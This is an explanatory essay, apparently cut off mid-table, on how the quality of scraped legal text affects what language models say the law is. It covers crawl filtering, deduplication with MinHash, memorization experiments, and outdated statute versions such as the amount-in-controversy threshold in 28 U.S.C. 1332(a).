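# How the Quality of Scraped Legal Text Affects What Language Models Say the Law Is

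## How legal text gets into a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from trillions of words of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to answer questions. People now ask these models legal questions, such as how long a tenant has to appeal, what a statute requires, or whether a federal court can hear a case. Some of the answers contain legal hallucinations, which are statements about the law that do not match the legal sources, such as an invented case or a misquoted section.

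Models learn much of their law from web pages. Most statutes appear on the web in many copies, some of which are years out of date, lost their layout when converted to plain text, or are cut off partway through. These defects are an obvious possible cause when a model gets the law wrong. It is harder to tell how much they contribute, because a provision goes through about ten stages between the legislature and the model's answer, and most of them can damage it. A short piece of United States law illustrates these stages.

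### From enactment to the web

Section 1332 of Title 28 of the United States Code gives federal courts diversity jurisdiction, the power to hear disputes between citizens of different states if enough money is at stake. When Congress enacted the section in 1948, the amount had to exceed $3,000. Congress raised the figure to $10,000 in 1958, $50,000 in 1988 and $75,000 in 1996. It did so through amending acts, which seldom set out the new text in full. The relevant passage of the Federal Courts Improvement Act of 1996 is an instruction to strike "$50,000" from subsection (a) and insert "$75,000".

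The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, part of the House of Representatives, carries out the instruction for federal statutes and publishes the consolidated text, which is the statute as it reads after all its amendments. Cornell Law School's Legal Information Institute and the companies Justia and FindLaw then put the section online for free, law firms paraphrase it, and judges quote it when they explain why their court may hear a case. Researchers use the free sites too. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) describes a New Mexico legal corpus with almost 16,000 appellate decisions from Justia.

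Language models now write some of the web's paraphrases of the law. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the web's most central sites and 27.5% on its least connected ones, and government pages had much less of this text than .com pages. A small law firm's site is probably among the less connected ones, so a model's mistake in the firm's explainer on diversity jurisdiction can end up in a later model's training text.

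### From the web to the answer

A web crawl is an automated copy of a large part of the web. Developers most often use the one from the non-profit Common Crawl, whose October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites had rules telling Common Crawl's crawler to stay away. Which copies of section 1332 the crawl includes therefore depends partly on whether their publishers allow it.

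Most companies don't disclose the next steps. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes them for the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models. The institute started with 104 Common Crawl archives, the last from December 2024, and ran extraction software, which turns web pages and PDFs into plain text. This produced 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules then removed 84.6% of them for being spam, too short, too long, not in English, or too full of symbols or repeated text. A whole legal code on a single page, or a fee schedule that is mostly figures, could easily fail rules like these.

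The next step, deduplication, removed repeated text and cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Most of the removed documents were exact copies. Among near-duplicates, documents that are almost identical, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. This rule is reasonable for most of the web but risky for law, because the crawl date records when the crawler visited a page, not the date of the law on it. The 1990 and 2000 versions of subsection (a) differ by two digits, so the rule would keep a neglected site's copy that still shows $50,000 over an official copy if the crawler visited the neglected site later. A last pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more and kept at least one occurrence. Subsection (a) now runs to roughly 800 characters, so a court opinion that quotes it in full could lose the quotation and keep only the discussion around it.

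The team then sorted the pages by topic and scored each for quality. It repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. The scoring program had learned what good text looks like from chatbot conversations and a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. Statutes resemble neither, so the scores probably favour pages that explain a law over the text of the law itself.

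Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model predicts each next piece of text in the corpus and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Olmo 3's corpus had about 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 76% of them from web pages and the rest from academic PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia. None of the sources was a legal collection. A "midtraining" stage then used another 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering, and the last stages taught the model to follow instructions.

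When a user then asks how much money must be at stake for a federal court to hear a dispute between a Texan and a Californian, a model without a search tool produces the continuation that its training has made most likely. Only the words around each figure in the training text could indicate that $75,000 is the current threshold and $50,000 is a former one.

### How much law a web corpus holds

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is one of the first inventories of a large web-text corpus. It covers C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl's April 2019 archive with 156 billion tokens, which Google had used to train its T5 model. A significant portion of the text came from .gov addresses, and 33.9 million tokens, about 0.02%, came from the US military's .mil sites. The largest single website was Google's patent database, which includes scanned documents and machine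 translations. Based on when the Internet Archive first recorded the pages, Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% dated from the previous decade. Others were ten to twenty years old, long enough for many laws to change.

More recently, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier to sort a 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl into 24 topics. "Crime & Law" made up 3.1% of the corpus, and 2.2% of the pages that a popular filter rated most educational. The category matches legal text only loosely, because it includes policing and leaves out tax and regulation, which fall under finance, and the legislative process, which falls under politics. A separate label, "Legal Notices", covers privacy policies and terms of service, which make up 0.6% of the corpus.

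Counting by web address is imprecise. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training corpus that includes government text, warns that governments outside the United States use endings other than .gov and that some spam sites imitate government addresses. So 3% is a rough ceiling on the share of statutes and decisions in an ordinary crawl, and the true share is probably well below it.

Developers who want more legal text can fetch it directly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus that includes 6.7 million court cases, the plain-text documents of the US Government Publishing Office and the federal rulemaking papers on Regulations.gov. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a small Brazilian model whose training text was 24% legal and legislative documents.

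### Four defects

The same legal text can occur many times in a corpus. Section 1332(a), for example, appears on every copy site and in thousands of opinions, although a lawyer would count all of them as one source. Corpus builders add more repetition when they combine ready-made datasets that all come from Common Crawl. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), deduplication removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly for this reason. Repetition helps a model memorize text, that is, reproduce it word for word or nearly so, which is useful if the text is current and harmful if it is not.

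A markup artifact is something wrongly left in or lost when text is extracted, such as a leftover menu, a stray page number or a flattened table. Lost indentation can matter a great deal in a statute. Section 922(g) of Title 18 lists nine classes of people in indented paragraphs, then returns to the left margin for the words that forbid all of them to ship, transport, possess or receive a firearm. Without the indentation, those words run on from the ninth class, people convicted of a domestic violence misdemeanor, and the ban seems to apply only to them. A lawyer would easily spot the error, but it would take experiments to find out whether a model learns to correct it.

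Fragments are pieces of a provision without the rest. C4's filter dropped every line that did not end in a full stop or similar mark, which removes menus but also badly damages legal provisions. On a page that sets out section 1332(a) in the usual way, the opening words, which contain the $75,000 threshold, end in a dash, and the first three numbered items end in a semicolon or the word "and". Only the fourth item, on suits by foreign governments, ends in a full stop, so only that item would survive. The $75,000 figure would remain in subsection (b), which lets a court deny costs to a plaintiff who recovers less than that. Amending acts are already fragments when enacted. The 1996 instruction contains both the old figure and the new one but does not state the rule.

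The last defect is old versions of the law, which lead to outdated answers. These were correct under an earlier version of the law but not on the date in question. A 1992 opinion that puts the threshold at $50,000 was correct when it was written. Deleted text is harder to detect than a changed figure. From 1988 until a 2011 act removed it, section 1332(a) also had a sentence that treated permanent residents of the United States as citizens of the state where they lived. A page that includes this sentence looks complete and official, and nothing in its wording shows that Congress removed it.

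### Reciting, stating and applying the law

Someone who knows a statute may be able to recite it, state its rule, or apply it. Reciting section 1332(a) means reproducing its words. Stating its rule means saying, in any words, that the parties must be citizens of different states and that more than $75,000 must be at stake. Applying it means deciding an actual case, such as by finding that a claim for exactly $75,000 is too small.

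A model can have one of these abilities without the others. One that recites the 1990 text of section 1332(a) perfectly still misstates current law. Even reciting the current text perfectly isn't enough to apply the statute to some questions, because part of the rule comes from court decisions. Since *Strawbridge v. Curtiss* in 1806, the Supreme Court has required that no plaintiff be a citizen of the same state as any defendant, but section 1332(a) doesn't include that requirement.

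*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), the best-known legal benchmark, tests whether a model can state a rule separately from whether it can apply one. It groups 162 tasks by types of reasoning that lawyers recognize. One example uses section 1332, which makes a corporation a citizen of the state where it has its principal place of business. An imaginary company sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. Recalling the rule includes recalling that the principal place of business is where the senior officers direct the company, as the Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010). The model must then apply the rule to the company's facts to conclude that its principal place of business is in California. One recall question in the benchmark asks for the four requirements for a class action in federal court, and the expected answer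 is "Numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy". The federal rule does not use the words "numerosity" or "commonality", so a model could answer correctly without being able to quote the rule.

What a test measures depends on how the question is asked as well as on its subject. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without documents or search. In an open-book test, the tester supplies the relevant text or the system retrieves it. The class action question is closed-book. Another LegalBench task is open-book: it explains that one body of law governs sales of goods and another governs services and real estate, then asks which covers the sale of a bicycle. Only five of LegalBench's 162 tasks test recall of rules, while well over a hundred give the model a text to interpret. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence about what a model absorbed from its training text.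 Defects in that text should show up in answers to closed-book questions.

### Two kinds of evidence

Researchers can test whether text quality matters by training models on different text and comparing them. Wettig and colleagues trained models of the same size, about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 29 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on nine general tests was 51.6% with a random sample of the corpus and 54.6% with a better balance of topics and page formats. Because only the choice of pages differed, it caused the gain. Data that is good for one purpose can still be mediocre for another. The mixture their method predicted to be best for a broad knowledge test raised the share of "Crime & Law" pages from 3.1% to 5.7%, while the mixture for a common-sense test cut it to 2.1%. None of the nine tests covered what statutes say.

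The other way is to test finished models, as legal benchmarks do, which has the advantage of being about law. Guha and colleagues tested 20 models from 11 families, but such models differ in size, training text and later training all at once. Cheng, Marone and colleagues also note in *Dated Data* (2024) that many developers do not release their training data. Suppose a model gives the outdated figure of $50,000 as the threshold for diversity jurisdiction. Old pages may have outnumbered new ones in its corpus, a filter may have removed the current text, the model may have met that text too rarely to retain it, or later training may have rewarded a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. The benchmark would record the same wrong answer in every case.

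Low-quality text and scarce text also tend to occur together. A small state that publishes its code as badly scanned PDFs is likely to have fewer court opinions, law firms and explainers online than California. If models do worse on its law, the bad scans, the shortage of text or both could be the cause.

Access to the training corpus can help explain a model's errors, but it does not prove their cause. Dodge and colleagues found that a model trained on C4 associated one ethnic group with positive statements more than another, and that the corpus leaned the same way, but they cautioned that they had not shown a causal link. The pattern of errors can still be a clue. An answer of $50,000, a figure Congress once enacted, suggests that the training data included old text. Old versions of the statute cannot explain an answer of $60,000, a figure that was never the law.

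## Repeated text in the C4 and Hubble experiments

Repetition is the easiest of these defects to study by experiment, because researchers can remove or add copies of a text and retrain the model. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, removed copies from C4, the filtered Common Crawl corpus that Google had used for T5. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted chosen texts into a corpus up to 256 times each, including the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights records. Both teams treated a model's ability to reproduce its training text mainly as a risk, for example to privacy, but users asking about a statute often want its exact words.

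### How software finds copies

The builders of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs, but Lee and colleagues still found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs in it 61,036 times. Lee and colleagues wrote one program to find passages that match word for word and another to find whole documents that almost match. Olmo 3's pipeline also includes both kinds of step.

The exact-match program joins the whole corpus into one long string and sorts its suffixes. A suffix is the text from any point in the string to the end, so the sorted suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin alike end up next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours, which shows that "ana" occurs twice. Whenever two neighbours share an opening of at least 50 tokens, the program cuts that passage from one of the two documents. Matches of under ten tokens are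 common in ordinary English, but the team checked 25-token matches by hand, found no accidental ones, and then doubled that length to be cautious. Sorting C4's 350 gigabytes took less than 12 hours.

A stray page number or footnote marker in the middle of a passage can cause exact matching to miss a copy. MinHash can still detect the copy because it compares documents by how much they overlap. It first breaks each document into shingles, which in this experiment were all the runs of five consecutive words. Section 1332(a) has 138 words and 124 different shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles that occur in either. If a scanner misreads one word in the middle of a copy of section 1332(a), five shingles change, so the two copies share 119 shingles out of 129, a similarity of 0.92.

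C4 has about 360 million documents, which makes some 65 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare directly. MinHash instead estimates the similarity of two documents from short signatures. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Every shingle in the two documents is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two minimums match only if that shingle occurs in both, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions, which gave each document a signature of 9,000 numbers.

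They then cut each signature into 450 bands of 20 numbers. Two documents become candidates if all 20 numbers agree in at least one band. For documents with similarity *s*, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The formula gives a probability of 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7, and under 2% at 0.6. For each candidate pair, the program then computes the true Jaccard similarity and the edit similarity, and counts the documents as duplicates if both exceed 0.8. To get the edit similarity, it divides the number of token changes needed to turn one document into the other by the length of the longer document, then subtracts the result from 1. The misread copy of section 1332(a) easily meets both thresholds, and so would an earlier version that differs from the current one by a single amended figure.

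Only exact matching removes quotations. A 5,000-word court opinion that quotes section 1332(a) in full has a similarity of less than 0.03 with a page containing only the statute, so MinHash keeps both.

### What deduplication did to C4

MinHash flagged 3% of C4's documents as near-duplicates, and one cluster contained 250,933 pages. The exact-match program flagged 7.2% of the tokens. Much of the repeated text came from pages built on templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates.

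Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied from the training data. After two training passes through the corpus, the share was 1.57% for the model trained on the original, 0.26% for the one trained on the version cleaned with MinHash, and 0.17% for the one trained on the version cleaned with exact matching. The models trained on the cleaned versions predicted ordinary text as well as the model trained on the original, and sometimes better.

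When a prompt came from a repeated document, the model trained on the original C4 continued with something close to the true text more than 40% of the time. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test on the same three models, checking whether each could produce the next 50 tokens of a training passage exactly when given its beginning. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on the original succeeded 3.6% of the time, and the model trained on data deduplicated by exact matching succeeded 1.2% of the time. Above about 100 copies, deduplication no longer helped.

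Carlini and colleagues suspected that the cleaning had missed copies, since no practical definition of a duplicate covers them all. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that near-duplicates, templates and pages with the same content remain in newer corpora even after aggressive deduplication. Near-copies still add to memorization, at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies, according to a result by Shilov and colleagues cited in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

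Carlini and colleagues also tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, and found that the texts memorized by models of every size included one kind of legal text, open-source software licences. Like a popular statute, a licence has fixed wording that many sites copy in full. This suggests that a model can learn to reproduce a legal text word for word if the web contains enough identical copies.

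Longer prompts also raised the completion rate. In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of them after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. Someone who types "What does section 1332(a) say?" supplies only about ten tokens, and none of them are the statute's own words. These figures therefore measure how well a model continues a quotation more than how well it finds one.

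None of this shows how many copies a model needs to memorize a passage, because texts with many copies differ from texts with few in other ways too. Carlini and colleagues found that T5 models memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because many of the less repeated ones were mostly blank space. The public Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on a corpus called the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of repetition either, as *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out. The deduplicated corpus has about 207 billion tokens and training used about 300 billion, so training made almost one and a half passes through the corpus and repeated much of the text.

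### Copies added at random

Wei and colleagues solved this problem by choosing the number of copies at random. They started with a filtered Common Crawl corpus, deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with their test texts, and inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of fictional people, chat logs and benchmark questions. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, both with and without the insertions, for a total of eight models. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not affect the models' general ability.

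One of the team's measures, shown below, is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a text inserted in its training corpus than to a similar text that was not in the corpus. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 means that the inserted text always gets the higher probability. All four columns are for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies inserted | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
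|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy of a passage has almost no measurable effect, and the larger model is affected by fewer copies than the smaller one. With Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave inserted text a measurably higher probability after four copies, but began to reproduce the passages word for word only at 16. A provision with a handful of copies on the web could therefore slightly influence a model's answers even if the model can't quote it.

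The human rights records were the experiment's only legal documents, and the test on them measured recall of facts about people rather than law. Wei and colleagues used the opening sentences as biographies of the applicants. They gave the model the text up to a personal detail, such as a date, and checked whether it supplied the detail. At 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly every time. This is encouraging for the recitation of statutes, since continuing a statute is much like continuing a court record. But the conditions were favourable, because each inserted text was a separate document that was never split, whereas a statute on the web often sits inside a longer page.

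Hubble's main finding is that repeated text is memorized less when it is diluted in a larger corpus. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion in nearly every test. Today's corpora are much larger. If only relative frequency counted, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to roughly 770 copies in Olmo 3's 6 trillion. The Hubble results don't establish a rule that exact, and bigger models memorize more, which could reduce the number of copies needed. Still, the corpus probably contains far more than that many copies of section 1332(a), and almost certainly fewer of a county's zoning ordinance.

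Memorization also depends on when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts confined to part of training. The finished model had not memorized the texts when the copies came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Snapshots taken during training show memorization rising while the copies arrive and fading afterwards. Most developers shuffle their corpora, which spreads the copies of a statute evenly, but many add a specialized stage at the end. Olmo 3's midtraining stage emphasized subjects other than law, so the model may have lost some of its memory of a statute's exact wording by the end of that stage.

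The team also expected models to memorize popular books better than obscure ones, because people discuss popular books elsewhere on the web. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter model showed only a slight one. If the same holds for law, commentary on a statute does little to help a model recite it.

### When exact wording is the goal

Hubble recommends enlarging the corpus and placing sensitive text early in training to keep a model from memorizing it. A developer who wanted a model to quote a tax code would instead repeat the code late in training, but ordinary deduplication removes repeated copies.

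Lee and colleagues acknowledged that they counted all copied output as bad, whether it was a phone number or a quotation that people would want a model to know. They also noted that closed-book question answering needs memorization and that they had not studied the harm deduplication might do. They worried, too, that exact matching could remove attribution and leave the content, because attribution text is often the same on many pages. This worry applies directly to law, since many legal sites print the same notice on every page to say who publishes the text and how current it is. If the notice is at least 50 tokens long, the program would strip it from nearly every page, and the model would learn the provisions without it.

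Deduplication probably reduces a model's ability to quote some laws more than others. In the C4 models, passages with more than about 100 copies were just as easy to extract after deduplication, which suggests that a model could still quote the most quoted federal statutes. The extraction rate for passages with fewer than 35 copies was already low, and it fell by two-thirds. Many state and local provisions probably belong in that group, so deduplication would make a model even less likely to quote them. This is an inference from general web text, because neither the C4 experiments nor Hubble tested statutes.

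Deliberately repeating legal text in training data can also make a model worse. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some unique text with repeated text while keeping the total amount the same. Results held up well with four repeats of mathematical text but got much worse with more than two repeats of Wikipedia text. A number of repeats that is safe for one kind of text may therefore not be safe for statutes.

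### Repetition or restatement

A model that can recite a statute may still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this problem in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The researchers trained models from scratch on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half the people, and finally asked them about the other half.

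When each person had only one biography, in one fixed wording, the models learned the text almost perfectly but answered few of the questions correctly. This was true even of a model with 682 million parameters trained on every biography 1,350 times. Using five versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. Rewording alone raised it to 41%, and putting the same sentences in five different orders raised it to 70%.

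Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure to how the models stored the facts. They trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. For models trained on a single version of each biography, accuracy was about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to 100%. These models had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. With varied biographies, the classifier could read the employer as soon as the person's name appeared. A model trained on a statute in one fixed wording could have the same problem. It might produce "$75,000" after the opening words of section 1332(a) but not after a question about suing someone in another state.

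As part of Hubble, Wei and colleagues tested this on real web text by training two more models on reworded versions of the fictional biographies, with a different rewording for every copy. Given everything in a biography except one fact, the original 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing fact 100% of the time, and the model trained on rewordings did so 89% of the time. But given only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings did better at high copy counts. Models trained on reworded multiple-choice questions, however, did no better than chance on the originals.

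Later experiments mostly agree. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), accuracy on new facts rose steadily with the number of paraphrases in the training text, for every model tested. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares models trained repeatedly on one sentence with models trained on varied examples of the same fact. After repetition, accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because many answers were only roughly right. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. A roughly right answer is often useless in law, where the difference between a 28-day and a 30-day deadline can decide a case.

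In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training the OLMo-2 models on 12 US federal appellate opinions, 12 computer science papers and 12 medical case reports, all too recent to be in the models' original corpus. One version of the training repeated the original texts, while others used paraphrases or new explanations of the same material. For the opinions, these explanations were casebook-style chapters, questions with answers and legal commentary. Every version had the same number of tokens.

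Paraphrases helped only when each training step included little other text. This may explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found large gains while Chang and colleagues (2024), who mixed in far more general text, found that paraphrases did harm. Explanations helped more consistently. In the set-up closest to ordinary pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model given only the explanations correctly answered 42.3% of multiple-choice questions about stated facts, compared with 37.2% for one given only the originals. On questions that required inference, the scores were 50.9% and 42.1%.

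The result was different for exact wording, which the researchers tested by measuring the probability that the model assigned to the original phrase when completing a sentence. On average, that probability was about one-seventh as high for the model trained only on explanations as for the one trained only on the originals. Training on a mix of originals, paraphrases and explanations gave the best result. The test covered short phrases rather than whole provisions, and the figures combine law with the other two fields. Still, it suggests that a corpus needs both the official text and writing about it. A corpus with one copy of a statute and a hundred law-firm explainers might produce a model that explains the rule well but misquotes it.

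Models also need practice with questions. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes models that saw 300 facts only as plain statements and then had to supply them in a list. The models never succeeded when training presented none of the other facts as requests. When training presented 20% of the facts as requests, none of them among the 300, the success rate on the 300 was 74%. With 5% of the facts the rate was 38%, and with paraphrased statements in place of those requests it was only 0.3%. A legal question-and-answer forum could therefore help a model retrieve provisions that nobody on the forum discussed, provided the model had learned them elsewhere.

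## Old versions in training data and the Dated Data study

Repeated copies help a model learn a statute, but the copies on the web don't all have the same wording. An amended section exists in at least two versions, and the older one has usually had more time to spread. *Dated Data*, by Cheng and colleagues, introduced a way to measure which version of a changing text a model has absorbed. The team tested Wikipedia and news articles, not law, but gave legal texts as an example of a source that changes often. The paper opens with a person who asks a model for tax advice without realizing that the model learned a version of the tax code older than its advertised cutoff.

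### Finding the version a model learned

Developers usually announce one training cutoff for a whole model. Cheng and colleagues defined an effective cutoff for each source, which is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected 5,000 of the most edited pages as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured the model's perplexity on every version.

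Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the *N* tokens of the text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Text similar to the training data has a lower perplexity, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

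The method works only with many texts. Suppose two versions of a 100-token passage differ in one token, to which the model gives a probability of 0.6 in the old version and 0.1 in the new. The new version's perplexity is only 1.8% higher, a difference that other changes to a page could easily hide. Cheng and colleagues therefore discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores each month and averaged the rest across pages. The results were stable with 100 pages but erratic with 50. Most tax codes have far more than 100 sections, so the same test should work on them.

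Models trained on the Pile matched Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, the date of the copy in that corpus. The RedPajama model matched versions from mid-2019, although its corpus included a copy from March 2023. Models of different sizes in the same family had the same effective cutoff, which suggests that the training data determined it.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the test on five newer models and found larger gaps. In the table, the stated date for Pythia and RedPajama is the date of the Wikipedia copy in their corpus. For the others it is the end of their training data.

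| Model | Stated date | Closest Wikipedia version |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | March 2023 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 |

The Wikipedia versions stop in April 2023, so the test could not have given a later date. That limit accounts for at most eight months of each gap.

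The models did have more recent text. Van Adrichem and colleagues also gave them sentence openings such as "In 2021 there" and found the first year for which a present or future verb became more likely than "was" or "were". Across 13 models, this year was on average within about 10 months of the end of the training data, while the Wikipedia test was off by 2.7 years. The verb test is the better estimate of a training cutoff, as Van Adrichem and colleagues say. But the Wikipedia test measures the age of the copies of one source, which matters more to someone asking about a statute.

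### Tests of newer and closed models

Perplexity tests need the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which many companies don't release. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looks for the dates at which the quality of their answers drops. OpenAI gave July 2024 as the cutoff of its open model gpt-oss-120B, but the drop came in September 2023. The average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, fell twice, from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The first drop may reflect thinner training data after early 2023, but the model also declined to answer more often, so some of that drop could come from later training in when to refuse.

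Models released in 2026 did better on a similar test. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. For each model, the study estimated the month by which accuracy had finished falling to its low level. For all five models with a stated cutoff, that month was the cutoff month or later. OpenAI states a cutoff of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, and the estimate was June 2026. Accuracy can still start to fall well before that month. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, the cutoff Anthropic states.

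These results don't rule out an old effective cutoff for statutes. Both event tests use new facts, such as an interest-rate decision in a particular month, which have no earlier version in the corpus. When a statutory threshold is amended, the old figure remains in the corpus and can still influence the model's output. A model could correctly answer that a legislature passed an amendment in 2025 and still match the 2019 text of the section.

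### Why old versions outnumber new ones

To find out why the models matched old pages, Cheng and colleagues searched the training corpora, almost 4 trillion tokens in all. For each Wikipedia page, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and compared them with every monthly version of the page. They counted a document as a copy if edits to less than 20% of its length would turn it into one of the versions, and they assigned it to the closest month. In RedPajama's corpus, over 80% of the copies dated from before 2023. The largest group was from around mid-2019, and perplexity was also lowest on versions from that period.

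One cause was old text in new crawls. A crawler saves whatever is on a page when it visits, and many pages never change. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic websites. Documents whose exact text had not appeared in an earlier crawl made up 92.4% of its HTML tokens in February 2013 but only 40.5% in June 2025. For PDFs, the share fell from 49.4% to 8.3%. Recurring text is not necessarily outdated, since an unamended statute should look the same every year. But adding a recent crawl to a corpus also adds a lot of old text, especially where a government publishes its laws as PDFs.

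The other cause was that deduplication missed many copies and versions. C4, for example, still contained pairs of documents that differed only in whitespace, and other copies differed in their citation numbers. The RefinedWeb corpus excluded every page from wikipedia.org, but other websites had copied the articles. A model trained on the corpus matched Wikipedia as it stood in about January 2020. Excluding an official statute site would likewise leave in the corpus any copies from commercial sites, whatever their date.

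Deduplication can also remove the copies that keep a model current. The Pile includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile did not get that extra weight. They did not match March 2020 sharply and had an earlier effective cutoff. This comparison is the closest the study comes to an experiment on what determines the effective cutoff, although deduplication changed the rest of the corpus too.

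These findings suggest that recent amendments to the law are at a particular disadvantage. Suppose a crawler has saved a page once a month since January 2013, and the provision on it changed in May 2022. A corpus that ends in December 2023 would have 112 copies with the old wording and 20 with the new. Exact deduplication would reduce these to one copy of each version, but only if all the copies of each version were identical, down to the whitespace.

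### When an amendment looks like a duplicate

Near-duplicate removal is meant to deal with such copies, but, as with section 1332(a), it can also treat the old and new law as the same document. How likely this is depends on the program's settings and the size of the change. Take a 200-word section in which an amendment changes one word near the middle. The section has 196 five-word shingles, and the change affects five of them. The two versions therefore share 191 shingles out of 201, a similarity of 0.95. If MinHash uses 20 bands of 20 hashes, the chance that it matches two documents with similarity *J* is

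1 − (1 − *J*²⁰)²⁰

The chance that the program matches two texts is 92.5% at a similarity of 0.90 and over 99.9% at 0.95. It would almost certainly count the current and the repealed wording as one document and drop one.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) probably used these settings. It lists 40 bands, but its reported detection rate of 92.5% at a similarity of 0.90 fits 20 bands, since 40 would give 99.4%. Its Japanese shingles were runs of five characters, not five words, so a changed figure affects an even smaller share of them.

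Other settings give quite different results. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the corpus's second version, RedPajama-V2, and experiments that used 13-word shingles with 9 bands of 13 hashes. A single changed word then affects 13 shingles instead of five. The table shows results for both settings on the 200-word section, with the changed words spaced well apart.

| Words changed | Similarity, 5-word shingles | Chance of a match, 20 bands of 20 | Similarity, 13-word shingles | Chance of a match, 9 bands of 13 |
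|---|---|---|---|---|
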